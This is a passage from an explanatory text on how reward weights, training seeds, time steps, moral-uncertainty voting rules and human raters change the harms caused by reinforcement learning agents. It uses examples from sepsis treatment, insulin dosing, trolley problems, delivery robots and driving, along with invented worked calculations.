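The averages also don't show how the differences between agents and physicians varied with the severity of illness. The SOFA score measures organ failure, with higher scores being worse. Among patients with scores below 5, the agents were five to seven times more likely than physicians to give vasopressors. For the most severely ill, physicians commonly gave maximum doses of both treatments, but the agents rarely did. If the physicians were broadly right, the policies would overtreat patients with mild illness and undertreat the most severely ill.

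A gap in the records may explain the undertreatment. Riachi and colleagues discuss an earlier sepsis agent with the same fault, whose reward penalised high SOFA scores. Severely ill patients nearly always received intensive treatment and still had high scores, so the agent associated intensive treatment with low reward. The records contained almost no severely ill patients who had gone without intensive treatment, so the agent could not learn that such patients would do worse without it.

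Physicians' choices are only a rough standard, and the study covered one algorithm and one database. It still supports the main conclusion that earlier researchers who had made slightly different but equally reasonable choices would have obtained very different policies, which would also have appeared better than current practice.

### Later tests of time steps

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. It kept the patients and the training procedure the same, and tested every policy on data divided into each of the four step lengths. No length was always best. With one version of the algorithm, one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the pattern changed with another version. The training discount factor was 0.99,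 apparently at every step length, so the discount per hour also varied.

The study suggests that different policies may have similar estimated values because there is too little evidence to distinguish them. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate. On the one-hour test data, the four policies from the more stable version had estimates between 93.3% and 97.6%, compared with 94.1% for the clinicians. The test set held roughly 2,750 stays, but few of them followed a course of treatment that the policies would have chosen. After reweighting for this, the estimates were only as precise as if they had come from 26 to 50 stays. Three of the four 95% intervals included the clinicians' rate. Many of the policies appeared to outperform clinicians while choosing very different treatments, and Sun and Tang say this may limit the policies' clinical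 usefulness.

A simulator can show which policy is really better. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained insulin-dosing agents on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients, with treatment decisions at irregular times. Some agents learned from the original timings and others from data grouped into two-hour or four-hour bins. The researchers then tested every agent on the virtual patients. All the agents trained on four-hour bins did worse than the policy that produced the data, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings.

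The usual check on past data failed to reveal the problem, predicting returns 1.5 to 3 times better for the agents trained on binned data. In the simulator, these agents only matched the original policy or did worse. One likely cause is that binning can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. In real intensive-care records, it did so for more than 70% of the paired glucose readings and insulin adjustments that fell in the same bin, so a high reading could look like the result of the insulin that doctors gave to treat it.

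The simulator is simpler than a hospital, and its decision times were random, which may exaggerate the damage. But of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used binned data and 45 relied only on checks against past records.

### A measure of dependence on tuning

Engineers often choose new hyperparameters for each environment, which can make an algorithm look more reliable than it is. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm's performance depends on this. They first put the scores from each environment on a common scale:

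Γ(e,h) = (p(e,h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

Here p(e,h) is the average return in environment e with hyperparameter setting h, and p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the returns observed there. The sensitivity is then

Φ = mean over e of [max over h of Γ(e,h)] − max over h of [mean over e of Γ(e,h)]

The left-hand term is the average score when engineers tune the settings for each environment. The right-hand term is the average score of the best single setting. Suppose an analyst tests a delivery robot in a city and a suburb with three settings. The figures are invented, and injuries are per 10,000 trips.

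| Setting | City score | Suburb score | City injuries | Suburb injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 |

With tuning, the robot uses A in the city and C in the suburb, and averages 0.95. The best single setting is B, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and six variants that rescale some of its inputs or internal quantities. They varied four hyperparameters, including the exploration bonus, at five values each. Testing every algorithm at all 625 settings on five simulated robots, with 200 seeds each, took more than 4.3 million runs. No variant both improved performance and reduced sensitivity to hyperparameters. The three that rescaled advantages, which measure how much better an action is than average, all improved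 performance but increased sensitivity. For two of them, sensitivity rose more than performance did. Engineers often adopt such rescaling to make tuning easier, so part of its apparent benefit may come from the tuning itself. The robots were fairly similar, and results could differ in other environments.

To adapt the measure to ethics, an analyst can replace return with harm and look for the minimum instead of the maximum:

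harm sensitivity = min over h of [mean harm over e] − mean over e of [min harm over h]

In the table, setting C causes the fewest injuries in the city and setting A the fewest in the suburb, for an average of 2 per 10,000 trips. The least harmful single setting used in both places is C, which averages 3.5, so the harm sensitivity is 1.5 injuries per 10,000 trips. Setting B, which an engineer would pick for its score, has the highest average, at 4.5.

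This version needs a minimum task score to rule out robots that barely move. If every setting must score at least 0.5 wherever the company uses it, B is the least harmful choice in both places. The harm sensitivity then falls to zero, although robots using B still injure 4.5 people per 10,000 trips. Zero sensitivity means that tuning for each place would not reduce harm, but harm could still be high and other settings could be less safe. To check whether other settings are equally safe, the analyst should also report the range of harm among settings with nearly the same task score.

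The original method's percentile scale can make a rise from one injury to two look the same as a rise from 100 to 200, so an ethical audit should keep harm in its own units where possible. The study also excluded settings that often made training break down, and left failed runs out of its averages. An audit should report such runs separately, since some of them may have produced dangerous agents. The choice of environments also matters, because adding many empty roads to a driving test would make almost any algorithm look insensitive.

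### Separating the effect of a weight from noise

An analyst can credibly attribute a change in harm to a reward weight only if harm varies more between weights than it would from differences between seeds alone. Suppose the analyst trains five agents with different seeds at each of three pedestrian weights. Each agent drives 100,000 test trips, so chance during testing adds little variation. The figures are invented and are in injuries per 1,000 trips.

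| Pedestrian weight | Pedestrian injuries, by seed | Mean | Cyclist injuries, by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9, 7, 10, 6 | 8 | 4, 7, 5, 3, 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 5, 7, 3 | 5 | 8, 5, 6, 7, 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 | 3 | 6, 9, 5, 8, 7 | 7 |

The calculation compares two quantities:

1. The variance between seeds at the same weight, averaged over the weights. It is 2.5 for both kinds of injury. Dividing by the five seeds gives 0.5, which is the variance that the three means would have by chance if the weight had no effect.
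2. The actual variance of the three means. It is 6.33 for pedestrians and 1 for cyclists.

The ratio of the actual variance to the chance variance is 12.7 for pedestrians and 2 for cyclists. With three weights and five seeds per weight, a ratio above about 3.9 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the fall in pedestrian injuries is very unlikely to be noise. The rise in cyclist injuries might be a harm transfer, but a ratio of at least 2 would occur by chance about 18% of the time. If the means and the variance between seeds stayed the same with 20 seeds per weight, the ratio for cyclists would be 8, which would be strong evidence of a transfer.

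Averaging the variance over all the weights works best when the variance is similar at each weight. It can be much larger near a switching point, so the analyst should look at the weights there separately.

Random seeds can shift results by several percentage points. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, the share of correct dose selections ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% over five seeds with the same toxicity penalty, which suggests a standard deviation of nearly 2 percentage points. If an analyst compared two penalties using five seeds each, the averages would have to differ by almost 3 points before the analyst could attribute the difference to the penalty.

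Testing one trained agent many times does not measure how much results vary between training seeds. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) tested a hospital scheduling policy on 365 simulated days, but trained it with only one seed. The paper acknowledges that this test shows how one policy performs on different days, not whether retraining would produce a better or worse one.

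Comparing averages without any measure of noise is also unreliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study of Atari agents in which a useless change appeared to help in about half of such comparisons, even with five runs per game. The survey also describes a common remedy, the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best quarter and the worst quarter of runs. This makes comparisons of algorithms steadier, but in a study of harm it could exclude the seeds that produced the most dangerous agents.

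The analyst can also vary a technical setting instead of the seed, such as the discount factor or the length of a time step, and compare its effect with the weight's. If harm changes more with the step length than with any weight under discussion, the step length needs at least as much justification as the weights.

A company usually deploys one trained agent, so the differences between seeds matter even when the weight has a clear effect. In the example, cyclist injuries differ by 4 between the best and worst seeds at each weight, while the average changes by only 2 from the lowest weight to the highest. Choosing carefully among the trained agents could therefore protect cyclists more than adjusting the pedestrian weight, provided the company tests the chosen agent again on new trips.

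## What if the weights come from moral theories or from people's judgements?

A designer who does not want to choose reward weights directly can derive them from moral theories or learn them from people's judgements. Either approach replaces a visible number with less visible choices, such as which units a theory uses to measure harm or whose judgements to learn from. A sensitivity analysis then has to vary those choices instead.

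### Degrees of belief as weights

Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Deontology judges actions by rules, and many versions treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who thinks either theory could be right is morally uncertain. Their credence in a theory is their degree of belief in it, written as a probability, so their credences add up to 1.

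One way to act under this uncertainty, to which *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) devotes a chapter, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the score that a theory gives an option. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turn the rule into a reward:

R = C₁·W₁ + C₂·W₂ + …

C is the credence in a theory, and W is the action's choiceworthiness according to that theory. The formula is again a weighted sum, with the credences as weights.

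Ecoffet and Lehman use small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. Under utilitarianism, doing nothing scores −X and diverting scores −1. Under deontology, doing nothing scores 0 and diverting scores −1, because by diverting the trolley the agent would cause the harm.

Suppose five people are on the track and the designer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology:

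diverting = 0.6·(−1) + 0.4·(−1) = −1

doing nothing = 0.6·(−5) + 0.4·0 = −3

If the designer scores deontology's objection to diverting the trolley as −1, the agent diverts it. If the designer scores the objection as −10 instead, diverting scores −4.6, doing nothing still scores −3, and the agent lets five people die. Deontology's ranking of the two options and the credences are unchanged. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that neither version is more correct, because nothing determines how many deaths in one theory equal one broken rule in the other.

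Knoks and Slavkovik have a more basic objection. They expect moral reasons, such as a promise or a harm, to differ in kind, so they think a reason should not be represented only as a number that can always be added to others.

A theory with extreme scores can also dominate the sum at a very low credence. If a theory with a credence of 1% scores diverting at −1,000, it subtracts 10 points from that option. Utilitarianism at 99% adds only about 4 points for saving four lives, so the agent does nothing. *Accounting for Context* (2026) calls such results fanatical.

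### Voting between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. They tested two voting methods.

In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode. A separate network for each theory learns how to allocate the votes, and the credences scale them. This removes the effect of the theories' different units, but in a single dilemma it also removes the effect of the stakes. Each network casts all its votes for the option its theory ranks highest, so a theory with 51% of the credence wins whether two people or ten are in danger. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the stakes of the second were unknown, the networks kept some votes for it, and the number of people in danger then affected the outcome.

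Nash voting also fails to select compromises. In another version of the problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favours pushing, deontology favours doing nothing, and diverting is a reasonable second choice for both. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley under Nash voting.

Variance voting rescales each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance across the available actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the rescaling cancels the change. This method responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were close.

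Rescaling the theories' scores allows an option that is never best under either theory to change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added such an option, a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. This widens the spread of utilitarian scores far more than that of deontological ones. After rescaling, the difference between one death and five becomes tiny, and the agent does nothing in many cases where it used to divert. Nash voting does not have this problem. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting systems, implies that no deterministic method can always respect unanimous preferences and always ignore irrelevant options, unless one theory alone determines the outcome.

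Choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, would avoid some of these difficulties but create a worse one. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours a disastrous action and the agent draws a theory at every step, it has a 63% chance of drawing that theory at least once in 1,000 steps.

The result can also depend on how a designer counts theories. Suppose a theory's credence sets its voting budget, and each vote uses up the square of its size. Deontology at 40% can cast a vote of √0.4, or 0.63, and loses to utilitarianism at 60%, which can cast 0.77. If the designer instead splits deontology into two kinds at 20% each, each can cast 0.45, and together they win with 0.89. Ecoffet and Lehman rejected this design for that reason. An auditor can check any voting scheme for this problem by splitting one theory into two identical halves, which should not change the result.

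### Maps of credence and stakes

Ecoffet and Lehman's networks take the credences as an input, much like a reward-conditioned policy, so one training run covers every credence. They ran each trained agent at every combination of 300 credences and 300 values of X from 1 to 10, then mapped the results, colouring each point by the action the agent took. Each map is therefore a weight sweep with 90,000 settings, and the borders between colours are switching points.

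The table shows the borders calculated from the published scores, and where they should fall in a simplified version with a single decision. Each figure is the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley.

| Rule | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, deontology's objection at −1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, deontology's objection at −10 | 91% | 71% | 53% |
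| Nash voting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting | 84% | 57% | 37% |
| Variance voting with the doomsday action | 97% | 89% | 78% |

With five people on the track, the required credence in utilitarianism ranges from 20% to 89%, depending on the rule. A designer who is 60% confident in utilitarianism would therefore get different decisions under different rules, so an audit that varied only the credences would miss most of the uncertainty.

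The variance-voting figures also depend on the range of X in training. At a credence of 60%, the simplified agent diverts the trolley to save five people if X ranges from 1 to 10. If X ranges from 1 to 20, utilitarianism's scores are more spread out, and the agent diverts only to save nine or more. Adding worse accidents to the training set would therefore make the agent less willing to act in milder ones.

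Each published map comes from a single training run, so the maps don't show how results vary between seeds. Training was unstable in several cases, mostly with Nash voting. For those, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the map they judged best represented the equilibrium and published the full series of maps in an appendix. Repeating the runs with new seeds would show how far each border moves.

In another experiment, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. With a standard learning algorithm, it often lied and then left the man alone, which neither theory supports. This training fault arose because the algorithm calculated the estimate for utilitarianism as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology won the vote at that step. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed the fault by training each estimate on the action the agent actually takes next.

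### Ranking the norms

A designer who cannot defend any exchange rate can rank moral norms instead. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, do this in 98 trolley-type environments. They score each policy from 0 to 1 with a weighted sum in which every norm outweighs all the lower ones together:

weight of a norm = (sum of the lower weights + 1) / β

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. With β at 0.01, the value in the paper's example, two norms get weights of 200 and 1. The longer rankings in the extended version of *MoralityGym* (2026) have six or seven norms. At the same β, six norms would need a top weight of about 21 billion.

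Such steep weights are often unnecessary and can weaken the lower norms. In one environment, doing nothing kills five people, diverting the trolley kills three, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. If the ban on personally harming someone ranks above minimising deaths, the agent should divert. The weight of 200 on the ban is 500 times the threshold for this, which is 0.4 because pushing saves two more people than diverting, out of a maximum of five.

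The size of the excess matters in training. Rosen and colleagues scaled the norm weights to add up to 1 and multiplied the moral cost by 50. If they used the example weights and counted each death once, saving two people by diverting instead of doing nothing was worth 50·(2/5)·(1/201), or about 0.1 points. The agent loses 1 point per step according to the main text and 0.1 according to the appendix, so one extra step towards the lever could cancel the benefit of saving two lives. With equal norm weights, the agent should still divert, but doing so would be worth 10 points.

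The results depended heavily on the training method. The table gives the scores for three of the 14 comparisons. Constrained policy optimisation is another method designed to keep cost below a limit.

| Environment | Task reward only | Lagrangian multiplier | Constrained policy optimisation | Fixed penalty | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
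| Seven-track switch | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The fixed penalty scored best in all 14 comparisons, while the Lagrangian agent did worse than random actions in 13. Random actions probably score 0.96 in the last row because they rarely push a person, and avoiding that earns nearly the whole score. The results for the separate norms are more informative. Agents without ethical training tended to protect themselves at other people's expense, while the fixed-penalty agents did the reverse.

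These scores compare particular settings more than methods, because Rosen and colleagues tested only one penalty weight, with a cost limit of zero and three seeds. They acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a dilemma in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

### Ratings from a language model and votes from drivers

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) asked a language model to rate actions from five moral perspectives, including consequentialism, deontology and care ethics. They combined the ratings into a reward using a method designed for merging sensor readings, which gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. This makes sense for sensors, because one that disagrees with four others is probably faulty, but a moral theory that disagrees with the other four may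 still be right.

The behaviour depended on the prompt, the language model and the combination method. In one task, a robot fetches milk from a room of babies and should comfort the crying ones without waking the others. When the researchers asked the language model to act as a "moral agent", without naming a theory, the robot woke more sleeping babies and comforted fewer crying ones. With a different language model, it did not always reach the milk. Replacing the combination method with a majority vote, an average or the highest rating also changed the results, by amounts that differed between tasks. Anyone auditing such a system would need to vary all three.

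In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) let drivers set the weights. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching a simulated junction vote on what the traffic lights should optimise. Suppose six vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits. The two possible light settings get scores of 0.55 and 0.45 from the network for stops, and 0.1 and 0.9 from the network for waits. Majority voting uses only the network for stops, so the first setting wins. Under proportional voting, the combined scores are 0.37 and 0.63, so the second wins.

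The units still matter in this design because Korecki and colleagues convert each network's estimates into ratings with a softmax function, which exaggerates large differences. An advantage of 0.1 minutes gives ratings of 0.52 and 0.48, while the same advantage written as 6 seconds gives 0.998 and 0.002.

### Two raters and 200 collisions

The driving agent in *The Ethical Decision Head* learned from two people with no formal training in ethics, who compared pairs of driving decisions and chose the more ethical one. A reward model, a network that predicts such choices, then scored the agent's actions. This score had a weight of 0.7, and the base reward had a weight of 0.3. In all 200 scenarios, a collision is unavoidable and the car can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

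The researchers measured how often the agent chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. With human feedback, it did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios, while accuracy without feedback peaked at 90.3%. The agent trained with feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Always swerving left would have scored 50% over the full set.

The researchers conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. Some of the evidence fits, since people often judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. But the agent would swerve right, and a reluctance to redirect harm should apply equally to swerving in either direction.

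The claim that it learned faithfully is also untested. The researchers do not report how often the raters favoured self-sacrifice, or how well the reward model predicted comparisons it was not trained on. In one chart caption, they give a different explanation, overfitting to "human preference noise". Their control condition, in which staying on course is always correct, shows only that the system can learn a constant answer.

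Comparing training with and without feedback cannot settle the question, because removing the feedback removes both the raters' opinions and the reward model. Two extra controls could separate them:

- **Artificial raters:** Keep the reward model, but generate the comparisons from the casualty-minimising rule. If the agent still never swerves left, the raters' morals are not the cause.
- **Mirrored scenarios:** Swap left and right in every scenario and comparison. If the raters' preferences caused the behaviour, the agent should now avoid swerving right. If it still avoids swerving left, the fault is in the training.

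Testing intermediate weights would also help. Suppose the base reward favours swerving left by 1 point, and the learned reward favours staying on course by d points. With a weight of β on the learned reward and 1 − β on the base reward, the agent stays on course when β·d is greater than 1 − β. At the actual weight of 0.7, d only has to exceed 0.43, so a fairly small error in the reward model could change what the agent does. Researchers could train agents at weights such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, then repeat the sweep with resampled preferences. The weight at which the agent switches to staying on course should be about the same each time if the preference is consistent, but would vary if the reward model is noisy.

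Two raters are too few to show that a preference is common. Even if both had always favoured self-sacrifice, they could have been unusual. If 22% of people held that view, two people chosen at random would both hold it about one time in twenty.

### Learning weights by comparing behaviours

In Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, the weights are explicit but a person never has to state them. The method first learns a separate reward function from each of several sets of demonstrations, such as one demonstrator helping people and another cleaning. It then shows a person two examples of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. The probability of preferring A to B, given weights w, is

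P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B list how much of each reward the two behaviours earn.

Suppose the weights on helping and delivering are equally likely to be 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. Behaviour A helps three people and delivers one parcel, while B helps one person and delivers three parcels. Under the first pair of weights, A scores 2.6 and B scores 1.4, so the person would have a 77% chance of choosing A, compared with 23% under the second pair. If the person chooses A, the probability that the first pair is correct rises to 77%. Choosing A again in the same comparison raises it to 92%.

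The units of the rewards affect how quickly the method becomes confident. If every reward in the example were twice as large, a single answer would reach 92%. Peschl and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each learned reward by the return its demonstrator would earn.

After each answer, the agent trains on the average of the weights that remain plausible. For its next question, it picks the pair of its own recent behaviours for which an answer would rule out the most alternative weights.

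In one test, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people and fight a fire. After 25 questions, it rescued 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. A second agent, whose entire reward was learned from 1,000 comparisons, rescued 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. It lacked the demonstrations and the built-in reward for fighting the fire that the first agent had, so the difference in results is partly due to that extra information.

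Peschl and colleagues also varied the questions and the answers in a delivery task. Informative questions produced behaviour closer to the stated preferences than random questions. Asking 50 random questions gave worse results than asking 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply increased the error. Even with 30% random answers, informative questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers.

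A computer program gave all the answers in these tests. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many questions, but a bias shared by human raters would not. Asking more questions would only make the wrong weights look more certain.

Some harms in the delivery task had no weight of their own. The agent broke more vases when its weight on deliveries was higher, because the delivery reward did not include vases. In a separate test without that reward, the program always preferred the behaviour that broke more vases, yet breakages fell during training. Both demonstrators had avoided vases, so no combination of their rewards favoured breaking them. Peschl and colleagues note that this protection works only if every learned reward is safe by itself. An audit should therefore vary the demonstrators as well as the people who answer.

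### What to vary when nobody states the weights

To test sensitivity to raters, an analyst should resample whole people rather than individual comparisons, because a thousand answers from two raters still represent only two people. Training on separate groups of raters also helps, because pooling can hide a disagreement. If half the raters would put weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on pedestrians and cyclists, and the other half would reverse them, pooling their answers would give roughly equal weights that no rater chose.

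The questions need to cover the harms that matter most, or the learned reward may rank a worse episode above a better one, as the fitted utility did in the Craftax study. An analyst can leave out one type of question at a time, reword the others, and check whether the trained policy changes.

Reward models need several seeds of their own, because two networks trained on the same answers can assign different rewards in situations the answers do not cover. Suppose an analyst trains three reward models for each of three groups of raters, then trains several policies on each model and averages their pedestrian injuries per 1,000 trips. The figures are invented.

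| Rater group | Injuries, by reward-model seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 8, 9, 7 | 8 |
| C | 4, 6, 5 | 5 |

By the same calculation as for the pedestrian weight, the variance of the three means is 13 times what differences between seeds alone would produce. With three groups and three seeds, chance alone would produce a ratio above about 5.1 less than 5% of the time, so the choice of raters clearly affects how many pedestrians the car injures.

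## What can be done when ethical behaviour proves fragile?

When a small change in the weights changes who gets hurt, designers can look for a policy that does tolerably well at many weights, cap each harm, or replace the weighted sum with another formula. Each of these options replaces a weight with some other number, and the outcome may be just as sensitive to that number. Designers can also publish their choices so that others can challenge them.

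### Choosing one policy for a range of weights

Suppose the delivery company has chosen a pedestrian weight of 3, but its advisers disagree about the cyclist weight, proposing 1, 2.5 and 4. The table gives each policy's score at each weight.

| Policy | w_c = 1 | w_c = 2.5 | w_c = 4 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 84 | 78 | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Swerve | 86 | 77 | 68 | 68 | 5 |
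| Slow | 76 | 74.5 | 73 | 73 | 10 |

Under the worst-case rule, also known as maximin, the company takes the policy with the highest worst score:

choose π to maximise [min over w of score(π, w)]

This gives Slow, with 73. Under the minimax regret rule, the company looks at how far each policy falls short of the best one available at the same weights, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

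choose π to minimise [max over w of (best score at w − score(π, w))]

This gives Fast, which is never more than 2 points behind. Slow trails by 10 points if the cyclist weight is 1.

Fast injures eight people per 1,000 trips and Slow injures two. A company could truthfully say it had chosen the policy most robust to its advisers' disagreement while running the one that injures the most people. Low regret means only that no adviser would gain much by switching policies, so a dangerous policy can satisfy all the advisers if they all give injuries a fairly low weight.

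Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because the worst-case rule leads to overly cautious policies. Their objection is stronger for penalties. With the task weight fixed, raising a penalty weight never raises a policy's score, so the worst case is always the heaviest weight in the range, and the advisers who proposed 1 and 2.5 have no influence on the result. If the top of the range were 3.5 instead of 4, Fast would have the best worst-case score, 74 against 73.5 for Slow.

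Regret also depends on the range. If the highest proposal were 7, Fast and Slow would each have a largest regret of 10. The company would choose Careful, a compromise that is not best at any weights, because its largest regret would be 7.4.

Regret also depends on which weight the company fixes at 1. Fixing the cyclist weight instead of the task weight means dividing each column of the table by its cyclist weight. This leaves the ranking within each column unchanged but shrinks the losses in the last column, where Swerve does badly. The largest regret is then 1.25 for Swerve and 2 for Fast, so the company would choose Swerve. Because regret compares losses across different weights, the company also has to decide which unit to measure losses in.

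### What the theory adds

In a known decision process, the worst-case rule is fairly easy to apply, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that with a finite list of possible rewards, finding the best worst case is therefore a linear program. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, plus a guaranteed score t:

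maximise t  subject to  t ≤ score(π, w_i) for every listed setting w_i

The regret rule has the same form for a finite list, because the analyst can first calculate the best score at each setting.

The solution may be a policy that chooses actions at random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the designer doesn't know which one earns a reward. Tossing a coin each time guarantees half of the possible return, whereas always taking the same action guarantees nothing. For the delivery company, using Fast on five trips in six and Swerve on the sixth would cut the largest regret from 2 to about 1.67.

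Grand-Clément points out that a random choice of treatment is hard to explain to doctors because it leaves part of the decision to chance. But excluding random policies makes the calculation harder. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the single non-random policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard when the possible environments can differ in their rewards and transition probabilities, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

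The policy with the best worst case can also depend on where the agent starts. When the rewards are known, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example with uncertain rewards in which no single policy has the best worst case from both states, because the reward that is worst in one state is not the worst in the other. A vehicle that starts in a district full of cyclists might therefore need a different policy from one that starts on a motorway, even with the same range of weights.

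### Settling only the weights that matter

A designer can often avoid robust choice by asking a few more questions, none of which requires anyone to state an exact weight. Suppose the cyclist weight lies between 1 and 4. The company could ask its council whether preventing one cyclist injury per 1,000 trips is worth at least two points of task score. If the answer is no, Swerve is best across the remaining range. If it is yes, the company can choose between Fast and Slow by asking the same question with a threshold of 3.67 points.

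Regan and Boutilier automate this kind of questioning. Their method finds the minimax regret policy, identifies which uncertain rewards most affect it or its strongest rival, and asks a yes-or-no question that halves the range of one of them. They tested it on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it needed fewer than 100 questions to find a provably optimal policy and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. By the end, about 68% of the original reward uncertainty remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

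In these tests, the answers followed a fixed true reward. A council whose members disagree might answer differently from day to day, and the method would treat each answer as final.

Another option is to prepare several policies and choose between them later. This suits a company that expects each city to set its own cyclist weight before the vehicles arrive. Lutz and colleagues developed an exact algorithm for choosing a small set of policies, and found that adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, often to near zero. For the delivery company, preparing both Fast and Swerve cuts the largest regret from 2 to 1, and adding Slow reduces it to zero. The company has to decide how many policies it can test properly.

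### Capping each harm

Suppose the company stops using exchange rates and instead allows at most three injuries of each kind per 1,000 trips. Fast and Swerve exceed this limit, which leaves Slow and Careful. Careful has the higher task score of the two, so the company chooses it, a compromise that no weighted sum would select.

That result depends on ruling out lotteries. If the limit applies to the average over all trips, the company can use Fast on two-thirds of them and Slow on the rest. This mix causes exactly three injuries of each kind and has a task score of 93.3, compared with 89 for Careful. Grand-Clément explains that when lotteries are allowed and the transition probabilities are known, every outcome that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another is optimal for some set of positive weights. Here, for example, Fast and Slow tie when the weights are 3 for pedestrians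 and 3.67 for cyclists. Any mix of the two is then equally good under the weights, and the limit determines the proportions.

The unit over which the limit is averaged therefore matters as much as its size. If the company used Fast in two districts and Slow in a third of equal size, people in the first two would face four injuries of each kind per 1,000 trips and people in the third would face one, but the average would still be three. A limit for each district would forbid this. The company could not simply copy the Craftax study's per-episode budget, because nearly all trips cause no injuries. A limit on each trip would have to apply to estimated risk.

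The table shows what happens when the company varies the limit.

| Limit on each harm | Policy without lotteries | Pedestrian injuries | Cyclist injuries | Task score | Task score with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Slow | 1 | 1 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | Careful | 2.5 | 2.7 | 89 | 93.3 |
| 4 | Fast | 4 | 4 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the limit from 2.5 to 3 multiplies pedestrian injuries by 2.5, so limits have switching points just as weights do. With lotteries, the average changes gradually instead. Separate limits can also shift harm from one group to another. If the pedestrian limit stays at 3 and the cyclist limit rises to 6, the best policy is Swerve, which injures fewer pedestrians than Careful but more than twice as many cyclists.

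A cap doesn't reward a policy for preventing more injuries once it is below the limit. Slow injures far fewer people than Careful, but under a limit of 3 the company still prefers Careful. The designer could correct this by adding a penalty for every injury while keeping the cap. With equal weights on the two harms, Slow would overtake Careful at a weight of about 2.8. However, the penalty would bring back the exchange rate that the cap was meant to avoid.

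The company also needs a margin for error. If it observes 2.7 cyclist injuries per 1,000 trips in testing, it needs about 81,000 trips before it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3, assuming that injuries are independent. It could run fewer trips if it aimed for a lower rate, but then it would have to choose how much lower.

### Thresholds and loss aversion

A priority ordering with thresholds works much like a set of caps. The agent first tries to bring the most important harm down to a threshold, then does the same for the next harm, and finally maximises the task score. With thresholds of 3 for pedestrians and then cyclists, the company again gets Careful. If it sets a threshold only for pedestrians, it gets Swerve. The main difference from caps is that the ordering still selects a policy when none meets the limits. A cap of 0.5 on each harm would rule out every policy,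 while the ordering would select Slow, the least harmful option.

Thresholds can make learning difficult. Early in training, an agent explores by taking random actions, so every way of finishing the task may seem likely to cross the threshold. The agent may then stop trying to finish the task.

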